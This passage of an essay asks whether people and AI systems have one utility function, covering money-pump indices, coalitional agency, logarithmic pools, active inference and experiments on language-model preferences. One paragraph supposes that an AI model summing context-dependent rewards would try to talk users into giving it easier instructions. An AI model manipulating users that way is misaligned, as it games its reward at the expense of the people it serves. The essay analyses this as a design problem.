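Byrnes also described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They care only about moving prices to numbers they find funny, not about how much pretend money they end up with. Anyone could easily profit from them. Another commenter said that the teenagers would soon run out of money, after which more consistent players would dominate the trading. That seems right about the market, but it doesn't make the teenagers irrational, because they got the funny numbers they wanted and didn't care about the money.

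Byrnes's point applies to people too, since Ana also cares about keeping her promises and winning her chess trophy fairly. Selection for outcomes could still have made her fairly consistent about food and money, but it can only penalise cycles that people run into. If she never has to choose between three particular holidays, a cycle in how she ranks them does her no harm.

### What consistency requires in a simple game

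The forum essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, works out what consistency requires when only the final outcome counts. You start with a whole number from 0 to 99 and have ten turns. On each turn you choose one of these operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

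An operation that would take you outside the range does nothing. Each number has a point value, and you score only the value of the number you end on.

To play well, you can keep a table of values. The value of a number on a given turn is the best final score you can still reach from it. If you have 23 on turn 5, you can have 23, 25, 22 or 70 on turn 6. So the entries in the table must satisfy

value(23, turn 5) = the largest of value(23, turn 6), value(25, turn 6), value(22, turn 6) and value(70, turn 6).

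This is an example of a Bellman equation. If the table gives 40 for 23 on turn 5 but 60 for 25 on turn 6, it contains a mistake, because you could add 2 to 23 and reach the position worth 60. We can see this from a few entries, without knowing how many points any final number is worth. So in this game we can tell that someone is being inconsistent without knowing their goal.

Wentworth then stops using the table and looks only at choices. Suppose someone always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If they follow this policy because they value what they end up with, the carrot must be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. A utility function can fit these choices only if all three foods are worth the same and the person is choosing arbitrarily among them. With enough cycles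 of this kind, everything gets the same value, and the result is again the constant function that fits any behaviour.

All this depends on giving points only for the final number. Wentworth shows in a comment that if moves can also earn points, we can take any table of values, work backwards from the last turn, and find points for each move that make the table correct.

A reader objected that Wentworth seemed to allow for nothing between pursuing a distant goal and behaving like a rock. Bob, for instance, may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably all the time. His honour might make him pass up a quicker way of paying his debts, and that would not be a mistake. Most of Ana's objectives also seem to be mixed in this way. The game leaves out chance too, and it doesn't show how much someone loses by being only slightly inconsistent.

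### How much shoppers could lose

Economists have tried to measure that last quantity from real purchases. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index based on what a trader could make from a shopper who violates GARP. If the shopper buys bundle x at prices p and bundle x′ at prices p′, the trader could buy each bundle when it is cheaper and sell it to the shopper when it is dearer. The profit is

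p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x),

and dividing it by what the shopper spent on the two bundles gives the index.

The man who bought apples and pears spent 5 on each of two days, and each day's bundle would have cost 4 at the other day's prices. If the prices kept alternating, the trader could make 1 on each bundle. That is 2 out of the 10 the man spends, so his index is 20 per cent.

Afriat's index also put his waste at a fifth, but the two measures can disagree. Afriat's index measures only how far we must shrink the budgets before one link in a cycle breaks, while the money pump index adds up the gains around the whole cycle. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases that are almost perfectly consistent by Afriat's index, although a trader could take nearly everything the shopper spends. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) also defends using the amount of money a trader could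 extract to measure how far someone departs from maximising utility.

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in an American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 households violated GARP. The average index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 of a typical monthly food bill of $213. This average covers only the periods that contradicted each other, so it doesn't mean that a trader could have taken $12.80 every month. Households averaged about three contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325. Older, poorer and less educated households tended to have more severe violations.

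Some of these contradictions may not be real, because the researchers used shelf prices and shoppers sometimes had coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject consistency for any household. They acknowledge that their test tends to miss real violations. But even when they assumed much smaller errors, the test rejected consistency in only about 5 per cent of cases.

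They also conclude that the households' preferences were stable, because someone who switched between two utility functions should have a large index. They checked this with ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. The index was 1.52 per cent between summer and winter and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring, so the summer peak didn't seem to produce extra contradictions.

But a small index is weak evidence of stable preferences, because it measures how much a person could lose, and she can't lose much when prices barely change. Suppose Ana wants only tea in one month and only coffee in the next. In the first month tea costs £1.05 a packet and coffee £1, and she buys ten packets of tea. In the second the prices are reversed, and she buys ten packets of coffee. Each purchase costs her £10.50 and would have cost £10 in the other month. A trader could make £1 out of the £21 she spends,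 so her index is 4.8 per cent, which is below the households' average, although her tastes have reversed completely. If she had bought each drink in the month when it was cheaper, there would have been no violation.

The supermarket test was also easy to pass by chance. When the researchers simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. They attribute this to the usual way of measuring a test's power, since random shopping can look quite rational. Still, households could have passed without consistent preferences, yet most of the real ones failed.

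### Does experience help?

The trader in the supermarket study is imaginary. Echenique and colleagues mention a debate about whether real traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market, but they don't take a side. Competition might protect Ana. If a second landlord knew about her cycle, he could offer the same swaps for half a penny, and the two landlords would undercut each other until each cycle cost her almost nothing.

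Experimenters can run the pump themselves. Ana chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $12 and the safer bet at $7. If she is willing to buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell her the long shot for $12, let her exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $7, leaving her with no bet and $5 less than she started with. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that when they traded with people this way, most stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds.

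In an experiment reported in 2003, the economist John List gave each visitor at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept whatever they had been given, while professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. Experience may have taught the dealers to ignore what they happened to own, though people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers.

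These results suggest that people can learn to avoid particular inconsistencies when they trade often and quickly see what they have lost. The supermarket data fit this less well, since older households did worse despite having had more practice at buying food. Ana will get little practice at choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child, because she'll make those choices only a few times in her life. Nobody is likely to offer her a penny to swap back, either.

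## Models of an agent without a single utility function

Little forces Ana to combine her preferences about careers or children into one ranking, so she may never have one. If she doesn't, Premise 4 needs another account of what makes her one agent rather than several.

### What counts as an agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* defines an agent with respect to a utility function as something whose responses maximise that function in all circumstances. This definition is too broad, because everything maximises a constant utility function, so the paper also defines a "non-trivial" agent, whose policy must change in response to at least some changes in how the world around it works.

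This excludes a thermostat. Levine imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat runs the air conditioner more, which makes the room colder still. Ana would notice and turn it off, but the thermostat only applies one fixed rule, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

The definition is still too broad. It would include a thermostat that reverses its rule whenever somebody rewires the doorbell, because the thermostat's policy changes with its surroundings and a constant utility function still fits it.

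Measures of goal-directedness can deal with this by giving no credit for a constant function. A common model of imperfect choice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option),

where β reflects how reliably the agent picks the better options. If the utility function is constant, every option gets the same probability, and the model predicts no better than guessing. So we can score a system by how far its best-fitting utility function beats guessing. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2024. Suppose Ana chooses between two lunches every day, and nine times out of ten she takes the one the function favours. A model that gives that lunch a probability of 0.9 earns about 0.53 bits of information a day over guessing, where perfect prediction would earn 1 bit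 and a constant function earns 0.

The twitching robot gets a perfect score on this measure if the utility function is allowed to reward twitching itself, so we still have to say beforehand what the function may depend on.

Levine mentions a measure that doesn't refer to goals. An AI system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks at which the system succeeds about half the time. On a set of software tasks, this rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. It's a good measure of what a system can do, but it doesn't show whether the system has one objective or many.

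### When a group behaves like one agent

If Ana's objectives are like the members of a group, it would help to know when a group behaves like one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* reports a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens. The citizens gain from their own country's pollution and suffer from the world's total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one utility function.

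| How the country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error when we assume nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, a single utility function describes a country of citizens who disagree very well. With a random dictator, it does worse than assuming that nothing changes. Part of that failure is due to chance, since no model could predict which citizen will decide. But the simulation shows that whether a group acts as one agent depends partly on how it combines its members' different aims.

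The parts of an agent can have different objectives from the one the whole agent seems to have. In the actor-critic method, the actor's only objective is to get a high score from the critic, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards. But the paper proves that in a simple one-step case we can correctly describe the pair as one agent that maximises the reward.

### Goals that bargain

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants a theory of agents in which this kind of bargaining is basic. In this theory, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of sub-agents that cooperate and compete, and each sub-agent may consist of smaller ones. The same theory should apply to people, companies and countries.

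*Coalitional agency*, an early forum essay on the idea, makes three assumptions. An agent's goals act like sub-agents that look after their own interests, including their survival. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic, and must bargain with them about it. Outside incentives affect bargaining power but don't dictate the result. Ngo's example is childhood goals, which can keep some influence over an adult who now has much cleverer ones. Ngo admits that all this is speculative. The assumption that a goal knows enough about its situation to protect itself is an especially big step.

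The standard theory already has an answer to what a coalition should look like, in the theorem of Harsanyi's that Pitis applied to work and play. If a group and all its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from an arbitrary constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

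Ngo objects that this leaves very little room for compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each values every cake equally, however many they already have. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the group's utility is

w₁a + w₂(10 − a).

If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the weighted total equals 4 + 0.2a, so the group gives Alice all ten cakes. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets them all. If the weights are equal, the total is the same however they divide the cakes, so the group is indifferent, and a tiny bribe would be enough to make it give Bob all ten.

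Alice and Bob can't fix this by adding a preference for fairness. A coin toss for all ten cakes gives each of them five on average, and so does an equal split. Each of them is indifferent between the two, so under Harsanyi's conditions the group must be too. The group also can't strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever loses the toss will want to back out.

The example depends heavily on the tenth cake being as good as the first. If *a* cakes are worth √a to Alice, and Bob's utility works the same way, equal weights give them five cakes each, while weights of 2 and 1 give Alice eight and Bob two. A weighted sum gives quite reasonable results with utilities like these, which are closer to most people's appetite for cake.

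### Efficiency and trust

Critics of Ngo's argument also point out that the best mergers do maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Suppose a bag of flour makes three cakes for Alice or one for Bob on Monday, and one for Alice or three for Bob on Tuesday. If they split each bag equally, they get two cakes each. If they maximise the total, Alice gets all of Monday's flour and Bob all of Tuesday's, and they get three each. In general, a plan is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If the parties may toss coins to choose between plans, every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

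Ngo accepts this but doubts that Alice and Bob can achieve it. On Monday evening, Alice has three cakes, and only her word obliges her to hand over Tuesday's flour. The most efficient arrangement might be to let Alice decide everything and count Bob's interests as her own, but Bob would be foolish to agree, because once she has the power she has no reason to keep doing so. Both will therefore want to keep some power even if that is wasteful, which is also why democracies tolerate a good deal of waste.

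People also can't see each other's utilities. If the group gives equal weight to whatever its members report, Alice can get all ten cakes by reporting that each one is worth 2 to her instead of 1. Ngo therefore prefers procedures that leave people little to gain from lying. In the best-known one, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice can guarantee herself half by cutting it evenly, without having to trust what Bob tells her. For a more complicated agent, Ngo suggests a prediction market to settle what it believes, an auction to decide which sub-agent's plan it follows, and a vote to settle what it values.

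Some of Ana's habits look like such procedures. She might have a rule never to work after eight, instead of weighing her report against time with her friends every evening. The rule is wasteful on the rare night when the report really is urgent. But without it, she could be ambitious enough to see every report as urgent and always choose work.

The trust problem is probably less severe inside one person than between two. The parts of a person live or die together, so evolution gave them less reason to cheat each other. Two computer programs could also agree on a combined utility function and jointly supervise building a successor that maximises it. Ngo replies that this works only if the programs have explicit utility functions, which neural networks usually lack. Even then, Alice might change herself so that she really gets furious without cake, to bargain for more.

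### Pooling sub-agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out part of this idea mathematically. They represent an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and take the logarithm of that probability as the outcome's utility. Sub-agents with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on combine into a parent whose probabilities are proportional to

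P₁^β₁ × P₂^β₂ × … × Pₙ^βₙ,

where the βs are weights that add up to 1. This is a logarithmic pool. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the parent still has a utility function of Harsanyi's kind. It doesn't always take the best outcome, though, but chooses at random and favours the better ones.

A sub-agent gains from the pool if the expected value of its own utility function is higher under the parent's probabilities than under its own probabilities. Suppose Ana has an ambitious part and a sociable part, with equal weights.

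| Ana's evening | Ambitious part | Sociable part | Logarithmic pool | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish work, then go out | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 | 0.90 |
| Work all evening | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Skip work and go out | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

Each part has an expected utility of −0.358 on its own. The pool raises this to −0.318 for both, because each part largely vetoes the other's temptation and their shared favourite becomes more likely. The plain average lowers each part's expected utility to −0.445.

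Lee and colleagues prove that a plain average, whatever the weights, can never make one sub-agent better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a dictator at random. This is awkward for coalitional agency, because one of the voting rules Ngo discusses for settling values also picks a dictator at random, choosing each voter's favourite with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

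With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either. Suppose Ana can only work or go out, and one part of her gives work a higher probability than the other part does. The pool's probability of working lies between theirs. The first part gains from the lower probability only if its own is below half, and the second gains from the higher probability only if its own is above half. Both can't be true, because the first part's probability is the higher of the two. With a third outcome, the pool can sometimes benefit everyone, but Lee and colleagues show that some sets of sub-agents can't all gain under any weights. They also show that when an agent gains from joining a group, one of its own sub-agents may still lose. For example, joining a running club might be good for Ana overall but bad for the part of her that wants to sleep.

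The gains in this theory are a little odd, because they are measured against a sub-agent that doesn't always choose its own favourite. If the ambitious part finished work and went out every night, its expected utility would be −0.105, which is higher than under the pool.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of different sub-agents. With two equal weights, we can choose almost any P₁ and make P₂ proportional to P²/P₁, and the two will combine to give P. So even if an ambitious part and a sociable part could together produce Ana's behaviour, that is no evidence that she has them. Requiring every part to gain rules out some divisions, but Lee and colleagues say that the parts needn't correspond to anything we could find inside a system.

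### Goals as predictions

The idea of treating goals as probabilities comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Levine compares it with the usual model of an agent that maximises utility. In active inference, an agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives a high probability to the observations it wants to receive. An observation *x* is surprising to the extent that g(x) is low, and the agent acts to avoid surprise. For example, a creature that strongly favours a body temperature of 37°C will cover up when the weather turns cold.

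Suppose Ana's goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. The surprise, −log g(x), is 0.105 for warm and 2.303 for cold. If she goes out without a coat, she has a 50 per cent chance of being cold, and her expected surprise is 1.204. With a coat, the chance is 10 per cent and the expected surprise is 0.325, so she takes the coat.

We can turn this back into ordinary utility by writing

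u(x) = log g(x).

Minimising expected surprise is then the same as maximising expected utility. We can also convert any bounded utility function on a finite set of observations into a goal distribution by raising *e* to the power of each utility and scaling the results to add up to 1. So replacing desires with predictions doesn't by itself get rid of the single utility function.

But an active inference agent also directly values what it expects to learn, whereas an expected utility maximiser values information only when it might lead to a better choice. The active inference agent might read the last page of a detective novel just to find out who did it. No fixed list of utilities for observations can reproduce this, because how much the agent learns from the page depends on what it already knows. This is a small departure from the standard theory, and it doesn't give the agent many objectives.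 Ngo complains that active inference doesn't explain how goals inside one agent compete, and wants coalitional agency to explain it.

The theory also doesn't make it easier to work out what somebody wants. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. If Ana takes an umbrella, she may think rain is likely and slightly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet.

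### Reasons before preferences

The alternatives so far all keep utilities, either in the parts of an agent or under another name. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a bigger change by denying that preferences are basic. If we say that Ana prefers teaching to law, we have only ranked two jobs. Without knowing her reasons, we can't tell what she'd think of a third. The paper proposes that people construct preferences from reasons and values in three steps.

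1. Evaluate: judge the options by each value that applies, such as kindness, beauty or health.
2. Commensurate: weigh these judgements against each other where the situation allows it, and leave a gap where it doesn't.
3. Decide: choose an action using whatever ranking results, even if it is incomplete.

The values in the first step are more complex than features like salary. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, Ana has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act brings them closer to doing it. According to the paper, she needn't go through all three steps each time, since she can store the results as habits.

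In a narrow setting such as buying groceries, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, and a local utility function describes them well. The paper denies only that these local functions can be combined into one for a whole life. Roles and social norms are part of the reason. Ana's aims change with her role, and some of her preferences consist partly of caring about other people's preferences or a shared norm.

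This model explains more about people than a ranking alone does, but it's harder to test. The second step can produce whatever weights fit the situation, or none, so the model predicts little until somebody specifies how that step works. We'd need to know in advance when Ana will weigh freedom against security and when she'll find that she can't.

The paper is more exact about machines. Suppose we give an AI assistant a reward R(s, c) that depends on both the state *s* and the context *c*, such as the user's instructions. This may look like having many objectives, but an assistant that adds up its rewards over time maximises

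U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(sₙ, cₙ),

which is a single utility function. If easy instructions earn it 10 and hard ones earn it 4, it has a reason to talk the user into giving it easy ones. The paper suggests that the assistant should instead have complete preferences only among futures with the same sequence of contexts, and no preference between futures whose contexts differ. It would then do each job as well as it could without trying to choose its jobs.

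This is the clearest case of an agent with many utility functions that don't combine into one. It doesn't describe Ana very well, because she'd much rather be at dinner with friends than at a funeral. But it gives an exact meaning to having separate objectives, and the difference would show in behaviour. A person with one function over all contexts should try to get into the contexts that score highest, while a person with separate functions shouldn't care which context they're in.

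### Counting utility functions

Some people expect AI systems to have context-dependent utilities because there are far more of these than utilities that stay the same in every context. Three outcomes can be strictly ranked in six ways. If a system can use a different ranking in each of four contexts, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities, and only six of them use the same ranking throughout. With more outcomes and contexts, that share falls towards zero. They argue that a neural network, which starts training from random settings, almost certainly starts with context-dependent preferences, and that training needn't remove them.

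The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that all possibilities are about equally likely. Networks and training methods make some patterns much more likely than others. By the same arithmetic, nearly all the functions that fit a network's training examples give nonsense on new examples, yet trained networks often do well on new examples. u(outcome, context) is also counted as an alternative to a utility function, although we can usually include the context in the outcome.

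The claim about training is better. Suppose training rewards a system for going from A through B and C to D. One system has D as its goal throughout. Another has B as its goal when it's at A, C when it's at B, and D when it's at C. They behave identically on this route, so they earn the same reward. But if training sometimes blocks the way from B to C, the first system will look for a detour and the second may get stuck. So varied training should favour lasting goals to some extent, which experiments could test.

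### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a utility function fits language models' choices. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), they gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which was better. They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility plus random variation. The fit was better for larger language models, and it held under translation into seven languages and changes to wording and capitalization. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models.

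Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on four subjects such as animals and government policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for each combination of model and subject. However, these choices were answers to questions about outcomes, and the paper's main finding is a gap between such utilities and what the models do.

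Simple rewording seems to have little effect on which things a model puts first. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes scenes in which a model must decide what to deal with first. In one, steady rain is falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. The researchers reworded 262 such questions and found no reliable change in how often any of the four models put the living creature first.

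*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same options as losses instead of gains changed how much risk all seven models advised people to take, much as it affected the students' choices in the disease problem. The researchers then rewrote the questions in a conversational style for three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average shift towards risk was 0.363 with both styles, much larger than the variation when a model answered the same question repeatedly. The models were therefore quite steady when the style changed, but quite unsteady when gains were reworded as losses.

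Trhlik and colleagues changed the task instead. They asked five models to make the same choices with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of tasks, and the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15. Rewording the questions had much less effect.

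In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes. Their broad rankings held up across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treats one life in one region as worth two in another, a change of that size would make it worth about five, or 0.8. This is a more serious problem than a few swaps in a ranking, because a utility function is supposed to fix these rates. A defender of a single utility function could add the task as an input. This may be sensible, because a model writing for Reddit may be predicting what Reddit users would say. But if it is, its answers aren't good evidence of what the model itself values.

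Models' choices also vary when the task stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking with independent random errors could explain this inconsistency, and found that it couldn't for any model or dataset, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. Suppose, for example, that a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent of the time, and A over C only 60 per cent of the time. If it had one ranking and made ordinary random errors, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because those two are furthest apart in the ranking. A mixture of several rankings could produce these figures, since 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is within the limit of 1 that Regenwetter and colleagues used for people. Several rankings, like Kalai and colleagues' rationales, can fit almost any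 set of choices, so the paper's finding that they also predict preferences better is stronger evidence for them than a good fit.
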